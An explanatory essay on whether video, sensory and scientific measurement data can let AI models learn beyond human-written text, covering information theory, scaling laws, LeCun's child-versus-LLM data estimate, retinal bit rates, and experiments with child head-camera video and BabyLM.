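# Video, sensory and scientific measurement data as routes past human-authored text

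## What counts as going past human-authored text?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn mostly from human-authored text, such as books, web pages, computer code and transcripts of speech. Such text is finite and contains only what somebody noticed and put into words. Cameras, microphones, DNA sequencers, satellites and robots also produce data, and people have described very little of it. Some researchers expect AI to advance by training on this data. Others doubt that video teaches a model to reason, or that instrument data is as free of human framing as it looks. They disagree partly because the phrase "going past text" covers several different claims. Telling these claims apart requires some background on how a model learns from text.

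### Learning by prediction

In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word. In an example from the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the text is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. Over trillions of words, the model learns far more than phrasing. For example, a model that reliably completes "The square root of 4 is" has learned a little arithmetic. Nobody has to label the data, because the text already contains the correct answers. The method can also be applied to data that nobody wrote, such as video or a series of instrument readings,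 because there is always a next frame or reading to predict.

Language models predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) estimate that an English token is about 0.8 words, or four bytes of storage. In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) also divided images into patches when they fed raw pixels to a model. Each picture of 224 by 224 pixels was split into patches of 14 by 14, which makes 256 tokens, as many as in about 200 words of English.

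Information is measured in bits, and a token count doesn't show how many bits the tokens carry. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A coin toss therefore carries one bit, and a pick from eight equally likely options carries three. An outcome with probability *p* carries log₂(1/*p*) bits, so the more predictable an outcome is, the fewer bits it carries. The word "all" in the example above carries about 1.2 bits, while a word the model had given a one-in-a-thousand chance would carry about ten. This quantity is also the model's error, or loss, during pretraining.

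Much of any text is predictable, and this predictable share is called redundancy. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), the mathematician Claude Shannon measured it with a guessing game. A person guessed an unfamiliar passage letter by letter, learning the correct letter after each miss, and got 89 of 129 letters right, or 69 percent. Shannon pointed out that an identical twin of the guesser, making the same guesses, could rebuild the whole passage from the missed letters and their positions, so the correctly guessed letters added no information. From further experiments, with up to 100 letters of context, Shannon estimated that English carries about one bit per letter, compared with 4.7 bits if all 26 letters were equally likely, and that it is roughly 75 percent redundant.

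Pretraining is much like Shannon's guessing game, with a model making the guesses. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) used four language models and found that ordinary web text keeps getting more predictable with up to about 10,000 characters of context. Shannon's results had suggested a plateau near 100 characters, so 75 percent is probably too low an estimate of the redundancy of English. Footage from a fixed camera is often even more redundant, because each frame nearly repeats the one before.

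Perplexity expresses a model's average error as a number that is easier to picture. Suppose a model gives the three tokens that occur probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Its errors on them are one, two and three bits, which average two, so the perplexity is 2², or 4. This means the model was as uncertain as if it had faced four equally likely options each time. Lower perplexity is better. Jurafsky and Martin warn that perplexity depends on how the software splits text into tokens, so it best suits comparisons between models that split text the same way.

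A scaling law relates a model's error to its size and its data. The usual form, which *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) sets out plainly, is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The term with N is the error due to the model's limited size, and the term with D is the error due to limited data and training. E is a floor that neither more parameters nor more data can lower. For language, the floor is the unpredictability of text itself, and progress slows as a model nears it, as *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (2026) explains. The best-known fit for language models, from the Chinchilla study of 2022, gave α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. With that β, ten times as much text cuts the data term roughly in half.

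The pattern also appears in data other than text. *Predict before you train* (2026) fits the same formula to models of particle jets, the sprays of particles produced by high-energy collisions. But a scaling law of this kind predicts error only on the kind of data the model trains on, so it does not show whether a model that improves at jets improves at anything else.

### Why text might set a ceiling

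Human-written text might limit what models can learn, because the supply is finite and because training a model to predict text rewards it for matching what people write. According to Jurafsky and Martin, scaling laws imply that a hundredfold increase in computing power calls for about ten times as many training tokens. Villalobos and colleagues projected that models would use up the stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032. A model's error is also lowest when its probabilities match what people write, including their mistakes. If nine in ten web pages about a drug repeat a wrong dose, a model that gives the wrong dose a 90% probability scores better than one that always predicts the right dose. The AI researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton, quoted in *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?* (Crouse, 2025), wrote that what models can learn from data made by people is "rapidly approaching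 a limit" in fields such as science, programming and mathematics.

Even a model trained only to imitate people can sometimes surpass them. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a model on transcripts of chess games and found that it sometimes outplayed every player in the data when it almost always chose the moves it rated most probable. Players blunder in different ways, so the blunders largely cancel out and the sound move remains the most probable one. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) adds that a model can also surpass its sources by gathering the knowledge of many specialists, or by combining pieces of knowledge that no single specialist held together. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how developers also go beyond imitation by training models on millions of chains of reasoning that the models themselves produced and whose steps a checker could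 verify. These methods don't require recordings of the world, which are one of several ways past human writing and so have to be justified by what they add.

### Perceptual, measurement and interaction data

Perceptual data are images, video and sound that record the world as a sense organ or camera receives it. A phone video of milk boiling over shows that the foam climbed one side of the pan first and how long it stayed at the rim, details that hardly anyone would write down. A model trained on a million kitchen videos may learn regularities about foam that no cookbook states.

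Measurement data come from scientific instruments and often record things that no sense organ can detect. If a biologist runs a spoonful of soil through a DNA sequencer, the output may include the genes of a bacterium that nobody has named. The sequencer has then recorded genes that no one has written about.

Interaction data pair what an agent did with what it then sensed. For example, a robot might pull on a drawer that jams, then lift the handle slightly and slide the drawer out. Because the recording includes motor commands as well as camera images, it shows that lifting freed this drawer and roughly how much lift was needed. Such data are well suited to training world models, which predict how a scene or system will change, often given an action.

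Whether a recording counts as perceptual or interaction data depends on which parts of it a training run uses. *Long-WAM* (2026) describes a robot model pretrained on about 2.3 million clips from robots and from cameras that people wore. During pretraining, the model learned to predict video without any record of the actions, so that clips from robots with quite different joints could be combined. The robot footage therefore served as perceptual data at that stage.

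### The volume, novelty and transfer claims

Arguments for training on perceptual, measurement and interaction data tend to merge three claims, though each can be true when the others are false. The **volume claim** is that there is much more of this data than text. The **novelty claim** is that it holds information missing from text. Transfer means improvement on one kind of task caused by training on another kind of data, and the **transfer claim** is that learning from this data improves a model's reasoning in general, including on problems that involve no picture or instrument. Tong and colleagues make all three claims in the opening of *Beyond Language Modeling*, where they contrast the limited supply of text with the "endless stream of signal" in the visual world, call text "a lossy compression of reality", and report synergy when one model trains on both text and visual data.

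A data source can supply many tokens but give a model little to learn. At one frame a second and 256 tokens a frame, a security camera over an empty corridor produces about 22 million tokens a day, as many as a couple of hundred novels. Yet "nothing happened" would cover nearly everything there was to learn from the footage, and no one would expect it to improve a model's logic. Most footage is richer, but it has the same limitation to a lesser degree. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an estimate that networked sensors could supply 10¹⁷ tokens a year, and identifies quality and relevance as the difficulty, since one video frame holds less meaning than a paragraph.

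The corridor footage contains the random flicker of every pixel, which the logbook lacks. By Shannon's measure, this flicker is rich in information because nobody can predict it. If the novelty claim meant only "more bits", it would also be true of television static. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) splits the information in a dataset into randomness and structure, where structure is what a model with limited computing power can learn and store. When the paper compared equal numbers of tokens of web text, chess games and small images, the images carried the most total information but the least structure, and over 99 percent of their information was random. The novelty claim is therefore worth making only about structure that a model can learn.

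The novelty claim can be true of very little data. The complete DNA of a typical bacterium runs to a few million letters at two bits each, or about a megabyte, the size of a long novel as plain text. If that were the only measurement data in the world, the volume claim would be clearly false, but the novelty claim would still hold because the order of the letters can't be worked out from existing text. There would be no particular reason to expect a model that had learned the sequence to get better at contracts or algebra.

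Chess also provides an example of transfer without the other two. Finzi and colleagues trained models on the same games, with the board position placed either before or after the moves. After some further training, both models solved chess puzzles about equally well, but the one that had seen the board first was clearly more accurate at judging which side had the advantage and by how much. It had received no extra games or facts. Having to work out the moves from the position had apparently forced it to represent the board more fully, which helped it judge positions. This is transfer within chess, which is much narrower than transfer to reasoning in general. The same paper describes a wider case using cellular automata, which are rows of black and white cells that update by a fixed table of eight entries. Training on the patterns helped models most on other tasks when the table generated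 complex patterns. The patterns contain no new information about the world, since text can state such a table in one line, and tables that generate simpler patterns can produce just as much data.

Conversely, a great deal of new data can produce hardly any transfer. Tong and colleagues trained one model on 520 billion tokens of text and another on the same amount of text plus 520 billion tokens of raw video. The second model predicted web text very slightly better than the first and a separate collection of notes slightly worse. Perplexity is a narrow test, and a model could reason better without predicting text better. But doubling the data with video did not improve text prediction as much as doubling the text would be expected to.

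### Captions, edits and expert labels

Most of the video and image data that developers use includes human-authored text. Multimodal models, which train on more than one kind of data, usually learn from pictures with captions, and a caption reflects a person's decision about what matters in the picture. Much of what the model learns can come from the caption. *Moving Alphabet* (2026), a controlled study of models that generate video from written descriptions, found that caption quality was crucial to both performance and training efficiency, and that later fine-tuning only partly repaired the damage from poor data. When such a model improves, it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the recordings and how much from the text.

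Data that look raw can still carry the influence of human-written text. Tong and colleagues used video without captions, but by default each frame first passed through SigLIP 2, an image-processing network trained on pictures paired with text. Versions that used plain pixels came fairly close to the default at answering questions about images, so the results don't depend entirely on that network. Text can also affect tests, because a model may be able to answer a question about a video from the wording alone. To measure this, *Watch Before You Answer* (2026) gave 17 models the questions and answer options from three video benchmarks without the videos. Its evaluations separate out the questions that need the video.

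Speech in a video is human-authored text in audio form. A filmed lecture on thermodynamics adds to the supply of words, but the physics in it comes from the lecturer. Edited footage is a less obvious case. A nature documentary may cut from a crouching lion to a bolting gazelle using shots filmed on different afternoons, and a model that learns this sequence has learned it from an editor.

Expert labels matter most for the ceiling. A chest scan is measurement data, but when a radiologist outlines a shadow on it and types "malignant", that label is human-authored text. Training a model to reproduce such labels rewards it for agreeing with radiologists, just as training a language model rewards it for agreeing with writers. If the training set instead pairs the scan with whether the patient was alive five years later, the target no longer depends on what any radiologist saw. People still built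 the scanner and chose whom to scan, and measurement data generally depends on human theory and choice in this way.

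## Has a four-year-old taken in more data than a language model?

The best-known version of the volume claim, which compares a language model with a small child, comes from Yann LeCun. LeCun is a Turing Award winner who left Meta in 2025, after years as its chief AI scientist, and now chairs AMI Labs, a company that develops world models. In *World Models* (2026), the slides of a lecture at Brown University, he concludes that a four-year-old "has seen more data than an LLM".

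The calculation assumes that a child is awake for 16,000 hours in four years, about 11 hours a day, or 57.6 million seconds. The two optic nerves, which carry signals from the eyes to the brain, together have about two million fibers. If each fiber carries one byte per second, the child receives two megabytes per second, or 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes (115 terabytes) over the four years. For the language model, LeCun assumes a training set of 30 trillion tokens at three bytes each, or 90 terabytes. A person who read for nine hours a day would need 400,000 years to get through it.

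The child's lead is so small that a different choice of round numbers reverses it. If each token takes four bytes, as Villalobos and colleagues estimated for English, the same text takes up 120 terabytes and the model has taken in more data than the child. LeCun also sometimes makes a weaker claim. At a 2026 conference in Paris, he put the child's visual input at about the same size as all the text on the internet, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*.

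The child's lead was much bigger two years earlier. In *Objective-Driven AI*, slides from a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024) gave the child "50 times more data" and added that 300 hours of seeing would be enough to overtake a model. He counted ten bytes per second for each fiber, for a total of about 1,150 terabytes, and ten trillion tokens of text at two bytes each, or 20 terabytes. By September 2025, in *SSL, JEPA, World Models and the Future of AI*, Le Cun (2025) was counting one byte per second for each fiber, which cut the child's total tenfold. His estimate for the text grew four and a half times because he counted three times as many tokens and more bytes in each.

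### From the retina to the keyboard

Measurements support the lower rate. In *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain*, Koch, McLean and colleagues (2006) placed guinea pig retinas on a grid of electrodes and showed them natural scenes with various kinds of motion. They recorded from seven types of ganglion cell, the cells whose long fibers make up the optic nerve, and found that the average rate for each type was between 6 and 13 bits per second per cell. The total for all 100,000 ganglion cells in a guinea pig's retina came to about 875,000 bits per second. A human retina has about ten times as many of these cells, so the researchers estimated, as Live Science reported, that it sends roughly 10 million bits per second. That is about ten bits per second per fiber, slightly more than LeCun's one byte.

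A retina in a dish might behave differently from one in a living animal, so Boissonnet, Tripodi and colleagues recorded from the nerve fibers of awake mice (*Awake responses suggest inefficient dense coding in the mouse retina*, 2023). These fibers fired far more often than those of anesthetized mice or isolated retinas but carried information at a similar rate. Other estimates vary more. The review *Artificial Visual Information Produced by Retinal Prostheses* gives averages of 13 and 21 bits per second for two groups of guinea pig cells, and only two or three for rabbit cells responding to flashing spots. One byte per second is a sensible middle value, but its uncertainty is much larger than the gap between LeCun's two totals.

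The answer changes far more depending on where one measures between the eye and behavior. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, the biologists Zheng and Meister (2024) start with the cones, the light-sensitive cells that provide color vision. One cone can signal about 270 bits per second, so the six million in one eye can signal about 1.6 billion. The retina compresses this signal heavily before it reaches the optic nerve. A nerve pulse conveys about two bits, and strong stimuli can drive a fiber to about 50 pulses per second, so each fiber carries at most about 100 bits per second, and a nerve of one million fibers at most about 100 million. LeCun's earlier figure of ten bytes, or 80 bits, per second was close to the per-fiber maximum.

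*The restless brain*, a review of the brain's spontaneous activity, estimates that the retina sends out a million bits per second, a tenth of the estimate from the guinea pig recordings. Only about 10,000 bits per second, by the same review's estimate, reach the layer of the visual cortex where signals from the eyes arrive.

People's actions carry far less information than their senses take in. A typist who copies a manuscript at 120 words per minute types ten characters per second. Since English carries about one bit per character, Zheng and Meister estimate that the typist conveys about 10 bits per second. They find similar rates in tasks where finger speed can't be the limit. In one record-setting blindfolded solution of a Rubik's Cube, the solver first inspected the cube for about 5.5 seconds. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so the solver took in 65 bits, or 12 bits per second.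 A champion who memorized a shuffled deck of cards took in 18 bits per second.

These are all rates of information in Shannon's sense, while LeCun's 90 terabytes of text is storage space. A fair comparison counts the text at about one bit per character instead of the eight bits a computer uses to store one, which reduces it to about 11 terabytes. The table applies each rate to the same 57.6 million seconds and includes both eyes for rates that concern the eyes.

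| Where one measures | Bits per second | Four-year total | Compared with 11 terabytes of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cones (Zheng and Meister) | 3.2 billion | 23,000 terabytes | Child has 2,000 times more |
| Optic nerves at full capacity (Zheng and Meister) | 200 million | 1,440 terabytes | Child has 130 times more |
| Optic nerves, scaled up from guinea pigs (Koch and colleagues) | 20 million | 144 terabytes | Child has 13 times more |
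| Optic nerves at one byte per fiber (LeCun) | 16 million | 115 terabytes | Child has 10 times more |
| Entry to the visual cortex (*The restless brain*) | 10,000 | 72 gigabytes | Text has 160 times more |
| Behavior (Zheng and Meister) | 10 | 72 megabytes | Text has 160,000 times more |

At the optic nerve, where LeCun measured, the child's lead grows from 1.3 times to about ten times. But this comparison removes more redundancy from the text than from the child's visual data. Shannon's one bit per character excludes whatever is predictable from the preceding hundred letters. The nerve figures still include what was predictable from the child's view a minute earlier, and a playroom looks much the same from one minute to the next. They also double-count signals shared by two fibers, and the two eyes see mostly the same scene. Removing all this redundancy would shrink the child's total by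 an unknown factor, and a factor of ten would erase the lead.

### Is redundancy a defect?

The podcaster Lex Fridman raised a version of this objection with LeCun in a 2024 interview, suggesting that language is already compressed and so holds more knowledge per byte than visual data does (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*). LeCun answered that language is only "a very approximate representation" of what people perceive and of their mental models, and that most human knowledge comes from observing and interacting with the world.

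LeCun accepts that video is highly redundant, but replies that self-supervised learning needs redundancy. Self-supervised learning means training by prediction, as in pretraining, and it works only if the parts of the data are related. A perfectly compressed recording would look like a series of coin tosses, and a model can learn nothing from predicting coin tosses. When a child sees a ball roll behind a sofa and come out at the other end, the second event is partly redundant given the first, which is why the child can learn from it that hidden objects continue to exist.

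This is a good answer to the charge that redundant data is useless, but it also weakens the case for counting bytes. Some redundancy, like that of the empty corridor, takes no understanding to exploit. The ball behind the sofa does take understanding to predict, but it might occupy only a few seconds of the child's 16,000 hours. No figure in the table, including the 115 terabytes, measures how much of the predictable part takes knowledge of the world to predict, and that is the amount that matters. LeCun's own proposed architecture is designed to ignore much of the detail counted in the 115 terabytes.

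### Four gigabytes for a lifetime

Zheng and Meister use their low figure of 10 bits per second to argue that people learn surprisingly little. A person who absorbed information at that rate, day and night, for 100 years would take in about 3 × 10¹⁰ bits, or just under four gigabytes. They describe 10 bits per second as the rate of a card-memorizing champion, but that champion's rate was 18 bits per second, which would give about seven gigabytes. Even 50 bits per second, the top of the range they list for recognizing objects, would give only about 20 gigabytes. By comparison, they estimate that the brain's roughly 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between its nerve cells, could store up to about 50 terabytes.

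One objection is that the brain may absorb a great deal that a person can never report. The 10-bit figure comes from tasks with right answers, which the person must produce by typing, speaking or moving. Someone who grows up near the sea may acquire a fine sense of how waves break without being able to put it into words, and a memory contest would not measure that sense.

Zheng and Meister answer with an experiment in which researchers raised kittens in surroundings painted with vertical stripes. Because the kittens could tilt their heads, they saw lines up to about 20 degrees either side of vertical, a range of 40 degrees instead of the usual 180. Their visual cortex partly rewired itself to match. If it had adapted perfectly, it would have narrowed the possible directions from 180 degrees to 40. By this estimate, the kittens' brains extracted log₂(180/40), or about two bits, from an early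 life spent looking at stripes.

The argument extends to other simple statistics, such as the usual mix of colors or of coarse and fine detail. These are much the same everywhere in a scene, so the brain can learn them once instead of separately for each part of the visual field. The estimate is also fairly robust, since recording the middle and width of the kittens' range to the nearest degree would still take only about 15 bits.

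But stripes are about the simplest thing an animal could learn from its surroundings. There are very many other things to learn that aren't the same everywhere, such as the shape of a friend's face, the way a wet towel hangs and the sound of a particular staircase. The kitten experiment therefore shows that one kind of unconscious learning takes few bits, but not how many bits other kinds take. Zheng and Meister concede that unconscious stimuli could in principle get around the limit, but say nobody has offered a convincing account of how. Their four gigabytes is best read as an estimate of what people can learn deliberately.

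Even if the four-gigabyte figure were right for everything a person learns, it would not refute LeCun, because a learner may need to take in far more than it keeps. For example, it takes about ten thousand tosses to be reasonably sure whether a coin is fair or lands heads 51 percent of the time, but the answer is a single bit. A finished language model also takes up far less storage than the text it learned from.

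A wide stream of input also helps a learner that doesn't know in advance which part of it will matter. In The Transmitter's interview *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, Meister gives the example of a driver whose eyes dart between the mirrors and the speedometer. Each glance requires a different 10 bits, which the brain must pick out of the billion or so arriving every second. A recording of only the 10 bits one driver used would be of little help to a learner with a different task. Written text resembles such a recording, since it preserves what its writers picked out.

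### Fewer words and a head start

If one counts only language, a four-year-old has taken in far less data than a language model. Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, estimates that a child in a talkative environment hears about a million words a month, or 60 million by age five. A child who hears much less speech may reach only six million. A 20-year-old who reads a lot may have taken in 400 million. OpenAI's 2020 model, GPT-3, trained on about 500 billion tokens, and the gap has widened since. The current training set LeCun describes has 20 trillion words, about 300,000 times as many as the child in the talkative environment heard and 50,000 times as many as the well-read adult took in. Yet even the child who heard six million words can go to school and learn the rules of a new board game.

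Something other than language must make up the difference, and LeCun's calculation suggests that it is sight. Frank offers three possible explanations, which may all be partly right. The first is the richness of sensory experience. A child who hears "cup" while holding one doesn't have to work out the meaning from millions of sentences about cups. The second is conversation. Adults simplify their speech for children and respond to what they say, whereas a model in pretraining can't ask a question. The third is what children inherit through evolution. Frank adds that part of the gap may come from unequal testing, because researchers usually give children simple tasks with plenty of help and give models hard ones.

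Blind children provide a rough test of how much sight matters. A child blind from birth may receive almost none of the 115 terabytes of visual data, yet such children learn to talk and reason. Human intelligence therefore doesn't require a large stream of visual data, so the optic nerve probably doesn't explain most of a child's advantage over a language model. Blind children still have hearing, touch and movement, so they don't show that a mind can develop from words alone.

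Inheritance is harder to assess. The human genome has about three billion letters at two bits each, which Zheng and Meister round to 0.8 gigabytes. They consider this a large overestimate of what the genome contributes to the brain, since only a small fraction of the letters encode genes and not all genes are active there. The genome is far too small to list the strengths of 10¹⁴ synapses, so it has to work through general rules. For example, the retina contains many millions of nerve cells but only about 100 types. Cells of one type connect in the same way everywhere, so a change to a single gene can alter the wiring in thousands of places.

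A small amount of inherited information can still replace a great deal of experience. Someone told that the coin in the earlier example is biased receives one bit and avoids ten thousand tosses. If evolution has built in a few comparable facts, such as that the world consists of solid objects that persist when out of sight, a child may need much less data than a model that has to discover them. In this sense the genome acts as a prior, a set of expectations held before seeing any data. Its size in gigabytes is a poor measure of its value, which depends on how well those expectations fit the world.

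Researchers disagree about how much of this knowledge is inborn. Le Cun shows a chart by the cognitive scientist Emmanuel Dupoux in which babies grasp object permanence, stability and gravity within about their first year. He treats this as learning from observation, which machines should be able to copy. Frank notes that other researchers think infants have "core knowledge" of objects, agents and events from the start. If they are right, a model might need far more than 115 terabytes of video to learn what a child learns from that amount. Even if they are wrong, some of a child's ability to learn must come from evolution, since many animals see about as much as a child does and never learn algebra.

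A child differs from a language model in its senses, social contact and genetic inheritance, so comparing their data totals can't show how much sight contributes. Researchers have run a more direct test by training models on video from cameras that young children wore on their heads, to see what a model can learn from a child's view of the world.

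## What do models learn from a child's-eye video?

If sight accounts for much of what a four-year-old knows, a model trained on video of what a child saw should learn some of the same things. The best-known collections of this head-camera video are SAYCam and BabyView.

SAYCam follows three infants from about 6 to 32 months of age. Their families recorded roughly two hours a week, for a total of 478 hours according to *BabyVLM-V2* (2025). BabyView has 868 hours from 34 children aged five months to five years. According to *Assessing the alignment between infants' visual and linguistic experience* (2025), BabyView's camera records clearer sound and a taller view than earlier cameras, so whatever a parent is talking about is more likely to be in the picture.

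Early work on SAYCam used the video without its soundtrack. *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child* (2020) describes networks trained this way and tested on 26 kinds of object from one child's surroundings. *Do Blind Spots Matter for Word-Referent Mapping?* (Shi, Cai and Stefanov, 2025) reports a later comparison in which a network trained only on this child's video told the 26 kinds apart 73 percent of the time. The network first needed labeled frames to match its internal patterns to names.

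Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) added speech in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*. They trained a model on 61 hours of one SAYCam child's video and the words spoken during it, and the model learned to associate words with the objects they name. In *EgoBabyVLM*, Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026) credit this work with showing that such learning is possible, but say its robustness and generality remain in question.

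### Seeing the physical world

*Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (Aw, Kotar and colleagues, 2026) tests how much a model can learn about motion, depth and objects, again without words. Its Zero-shot World Model (ZWM) trains on pairs of frames taken 150 to 450 milliseconds apart, each divided into 1,024 patches. The model receives the whole first frame and a random tenth of the second frame's patches, and predicts the remaining patches.

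Suppose a cup slides to the left between the two frames. The first frame shows what the cup looks like, and the hundred or so visible patches of the second show where things have moved. To predict the hidden patches, the model has to infer that the cup's pixels move together while the table stays still. In one test, revealing just 10 of the 1,024 patches cut the prediction error by 65 percent.

"Zero-shot" means that the model then performs tasks without labeled examples or further training. The researchers change its input slightly, run it again and compare the two predictions:

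- **Motion:** They paint a white dot on a point in the first frame and look for where the dot turns up in the predicted second frame.
- **Depth:** They do the same with two pictures taken side by side, like the views from two eyes. Nearby points shift more than distant ones.
- **Objects:** They move one patch of an object and see which other pixels the model moves along with it.
- **Physics:** They reveal where a hand ends up and check whether the model correctly predicts what happens to the things it touched.

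The table gives the results as percentages. BabyZWM is the version trained on BabyView, and the ranges cover a small and a large model. The comparison with V-JEPA2 is especially interesting because V-JEPA2 is the kind of video model LeCun favors, which predicts abstract features of the missing parts instead of their pixels.

| Test | BabyZWM | ZWM trained on 7,000 hours of varied video | Best specialist trained with labels | V-JEPA2 trained on BabyView |
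|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion: points located, averaged over five error margins | 62–65 | 71–74 | 63 | 22 |
| Depth: pairs of points ordered correctly (chance is 50) | 89–94 | 96–98 | 100 | 68 |
| Objects: overlap with the true outline | 50 | 52–61 | 62 | 37 |
| Physics: prediction closer to the real outcome than to the starting scene (chance is 50) | 94–95 | 98–100 | none | 37 |

These are strong results for a model trained without labels on only a few months' worth of a child's waking hours, but some of the comparisons favor it. The specialist motion models were given only two frames, and one of them reached 75 percent when given the whole video. On depth, BabyZWM used two images, while most of the models it was compared with used one. People given a single image scored 84.5 percent, and the specialist model that also used two made no mistakes. The physics test is lenient because a blurry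 prediction passes if it is closer to the outcome than to the starting scene. The test also covers only a fraction of a second, so it can't show whether the model has learned that a hidden object still exists.

A version trained on 132 hours of video from one child, less than two weeks of waking life, did about as well as BabyZWM on most tasks, even when it received the clips roughly in the order the child lived them. This supports the view that a child's visual experience is rich in things a model can learn. But 132 hours is less than 1 percent of the 16,000 hours in LeCun's calculation. If so little video is enough for these abilities, the volume of a child's visual data can't explain them.

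The training method mattered a great deal. When Aw and colleagues trained the small model on the same video but hid 90 percent of both frames, its depth score fell from 94 to 72 percent. V-JEPA2 scored 96 percent on physics after its standard training but 37 percent after training on BabyView. The lower score is below chance, which means its predictions usually stayed closer to the starting scene. It still learned something from BabyView, since with a labeled readout it could sort photographs into 1,000 categories with 53 percent accuracy.

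People also designed the white dot and the other procedures that turn ZWM's predictions into answers. Aw and colleagues suggest that evolution may have wired similar procedures into the brain. On this account, a child inherits a compact method for learning and for using what it has learned, but gets the knowledge from experience. The results show that this combination can work, but not that children rely on it.

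### Linking words to what the camera sees

Lin and colleagues used nearly the same recordings, 863 hours of BabyView, to test whether a model could learn what words refer to. They first measured how well the speech matched the picture. CLIP, a model trained on captioned images from the web, scored how well each utterance fitted the frames recorded while someone was saying it. The researchers then shuffled the utterances among the frames and scored them again. Their alignment measure is

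A = JSD(P ‖ Q)

where P is the spread of scores for the true pairs, Q is the spread for the shuffled pairs, and JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much the two differ. It is 0 if shuffling makes no difference and 1 if the two sets of scores don't overlap at all. It can also be read as the number of bits that one score reveals, on average, about whether a pair is true or shuffled.

When CLIP was used to score how well words matched images, curated image captions scored 0.916, instructional videos 0.193 and BabyView 0.012. A caption describes its picture, but a parent may say "let's find your shoes" while the child is looking at the fridge. CLIP also learned from captions, so it may miss some of the links between everyday speech and what the child sees. The gap remained large with a stronger scoring model, which gave BabyView 0.059 and the captions 0.969.

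The researchers then trained two families of model on each dataset. CLIP+ learns to match pictures with sentences, and LLaVA learns to write the sentence that goes with a picture. They tested the models on about 3,700 two-choice questions about nouns, adjectives and simple grammar, where guessing would score 50 percent. After training on BabyView, CLIP+ scored 53.6 percent and LLaVA 50.5 percent. They scored 66.5 and 61.9 percent after training on a similar number of captioned images instead.

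To test whether alignment was responsible, Lin and colleagues gave a growing share of the images the wrong caption. CLIP+ fell to chance when every caption was wrong, but still scored 61.2 percent when three in four were wrong. So a model can learn even when much of the speech is mismatched, as long as some of it clearly describes the picture. Alignment matters, but BabyView also differs from captioned photographs in other ways, such as blur and odd camera angles, which may account for part of the gap.

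This result doesn't prove that child's-eye video can't teach words. Each dataset had 1.12 million words of text, about what Frank estimates a child in a talkative home hears in a month. The models were small and processed single frames, so they would miss the link between a word and an object that appeared a few seconds later. The test pictures were computer-generated photographs and cartoons, which look different from a toddler's view of the kitchen, so a model could have learned the word for the family's own cup and still failed the test.

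This result is compatible with the success of ZWM, and Frank is an author of both papers. ZWM learns by predicting the next frame, which the recording always contains. A model that learns words from the same recording has to rely on speech that seldom describes what is in view. The visual and text halves of the models in *EgoBabyVLM* each learned a fair amount from BabyView, but the models failed to connect them. Before the researchers joined the halves, the visual half could sort photographs into 1,000 categories with 53 percent accuracy, using a readout that used labels. The text half scored 72 percent on tests of grammar and word meaning where chance was 50.

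### Do pictures help small language models?

The yearly BabyLM challenge asks entrants to train language models on at most 100 million words, more than a child hears by age 13. In 2024 the organizers added a track for models that also learn from images. They supplied 50 million words of ordinary text and 50 million words of captions for 2.9 million images, and let entrants use any number of other images. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (Hu, Mueller and colleagues, 2024) reports that three teams submitted eight models. None beat the organizers' baseline models, so the track had no winner.

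The best baseline with images averaged 65.2 on the text tests, and the best one without averaged 64.8. The two had different designs and learned from different text, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of pictures. A test of everyday knowledge, including the physical properties of things, may be more informative because pictures might be expected to help there. The baseline with images scored 52.7 percent on it and the one without scored 51.9, both close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. A text-only entry with a better training method reached 58.4 percent.

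One explanation from Hu and colleagues is that models answer from the words or the picture alone instead of combining them. They also cite earlier work in which the benefit of pictures could fade with longer training. The 2025 contest reused the same image baselines. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that entries beat the baselines only in the smallest text-only track and in a new track where models learned from a teacher's feedback. One image entry, *Looking to Learn*, matched or beat the image baselines on five tests, though. It learned by itself to rely more on the picture for content words, such as nouns, and more on the text for function words, such as "of".

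Lin and colleagues found no benefit from BabyView either. Learning to connect words with video lowered CLIP+'s text score from 72.4 to 71.4 percent and LLaVA's from 58.8 to 54.6 percent. At this scale, there is little sign that pictures improve a model's command of language.

### What the camera misses

Children learn words from speech that mostly doesn't describe what is in front of them, and nobody has built a model that does this well. Lin and colleagues suggest that models need to track what people are talking about over longer stretches of time, because people often talk about something that has just happened or is about to happen. They also point to social cues. A toddler who hears "look at that!" can follow the speaker's eyes or finger to the right object.

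A head camera records only some of these cues. It shows where the child's head is pointing but not where the eyes are looking. According to *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets* (2025), 80 percent of children's gaze falls within 20 degrees of the center of the image, but an area that wide can hold several toys. The models also work from transcripts instead of audio, so they lose the tone of voice that might mark a word as important.

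The camera doesn't record touch or effort. When a child picks up a full cup, the video shows the hand closing and the cup rising, but not how heavy the cup felt or how tightly the child had to grip it. The child also chose to pick it up and could try again with two hands, while a model trained on the video can't affect what happens. In the terms used earlier, the model gets only perceptual data from an event that gave the child interaction data.

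Most of a child's life also goes unrecorded. SAYCam recorded each infant for two hours a week, less than 3 percent of the time the infant spent awake. BabyView, the largest collection of its kind, totals about 5 percent of the 16,000 hours that LeCun counts and averages only about 26 hours per child.

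## How much video, image and sensor data exists?

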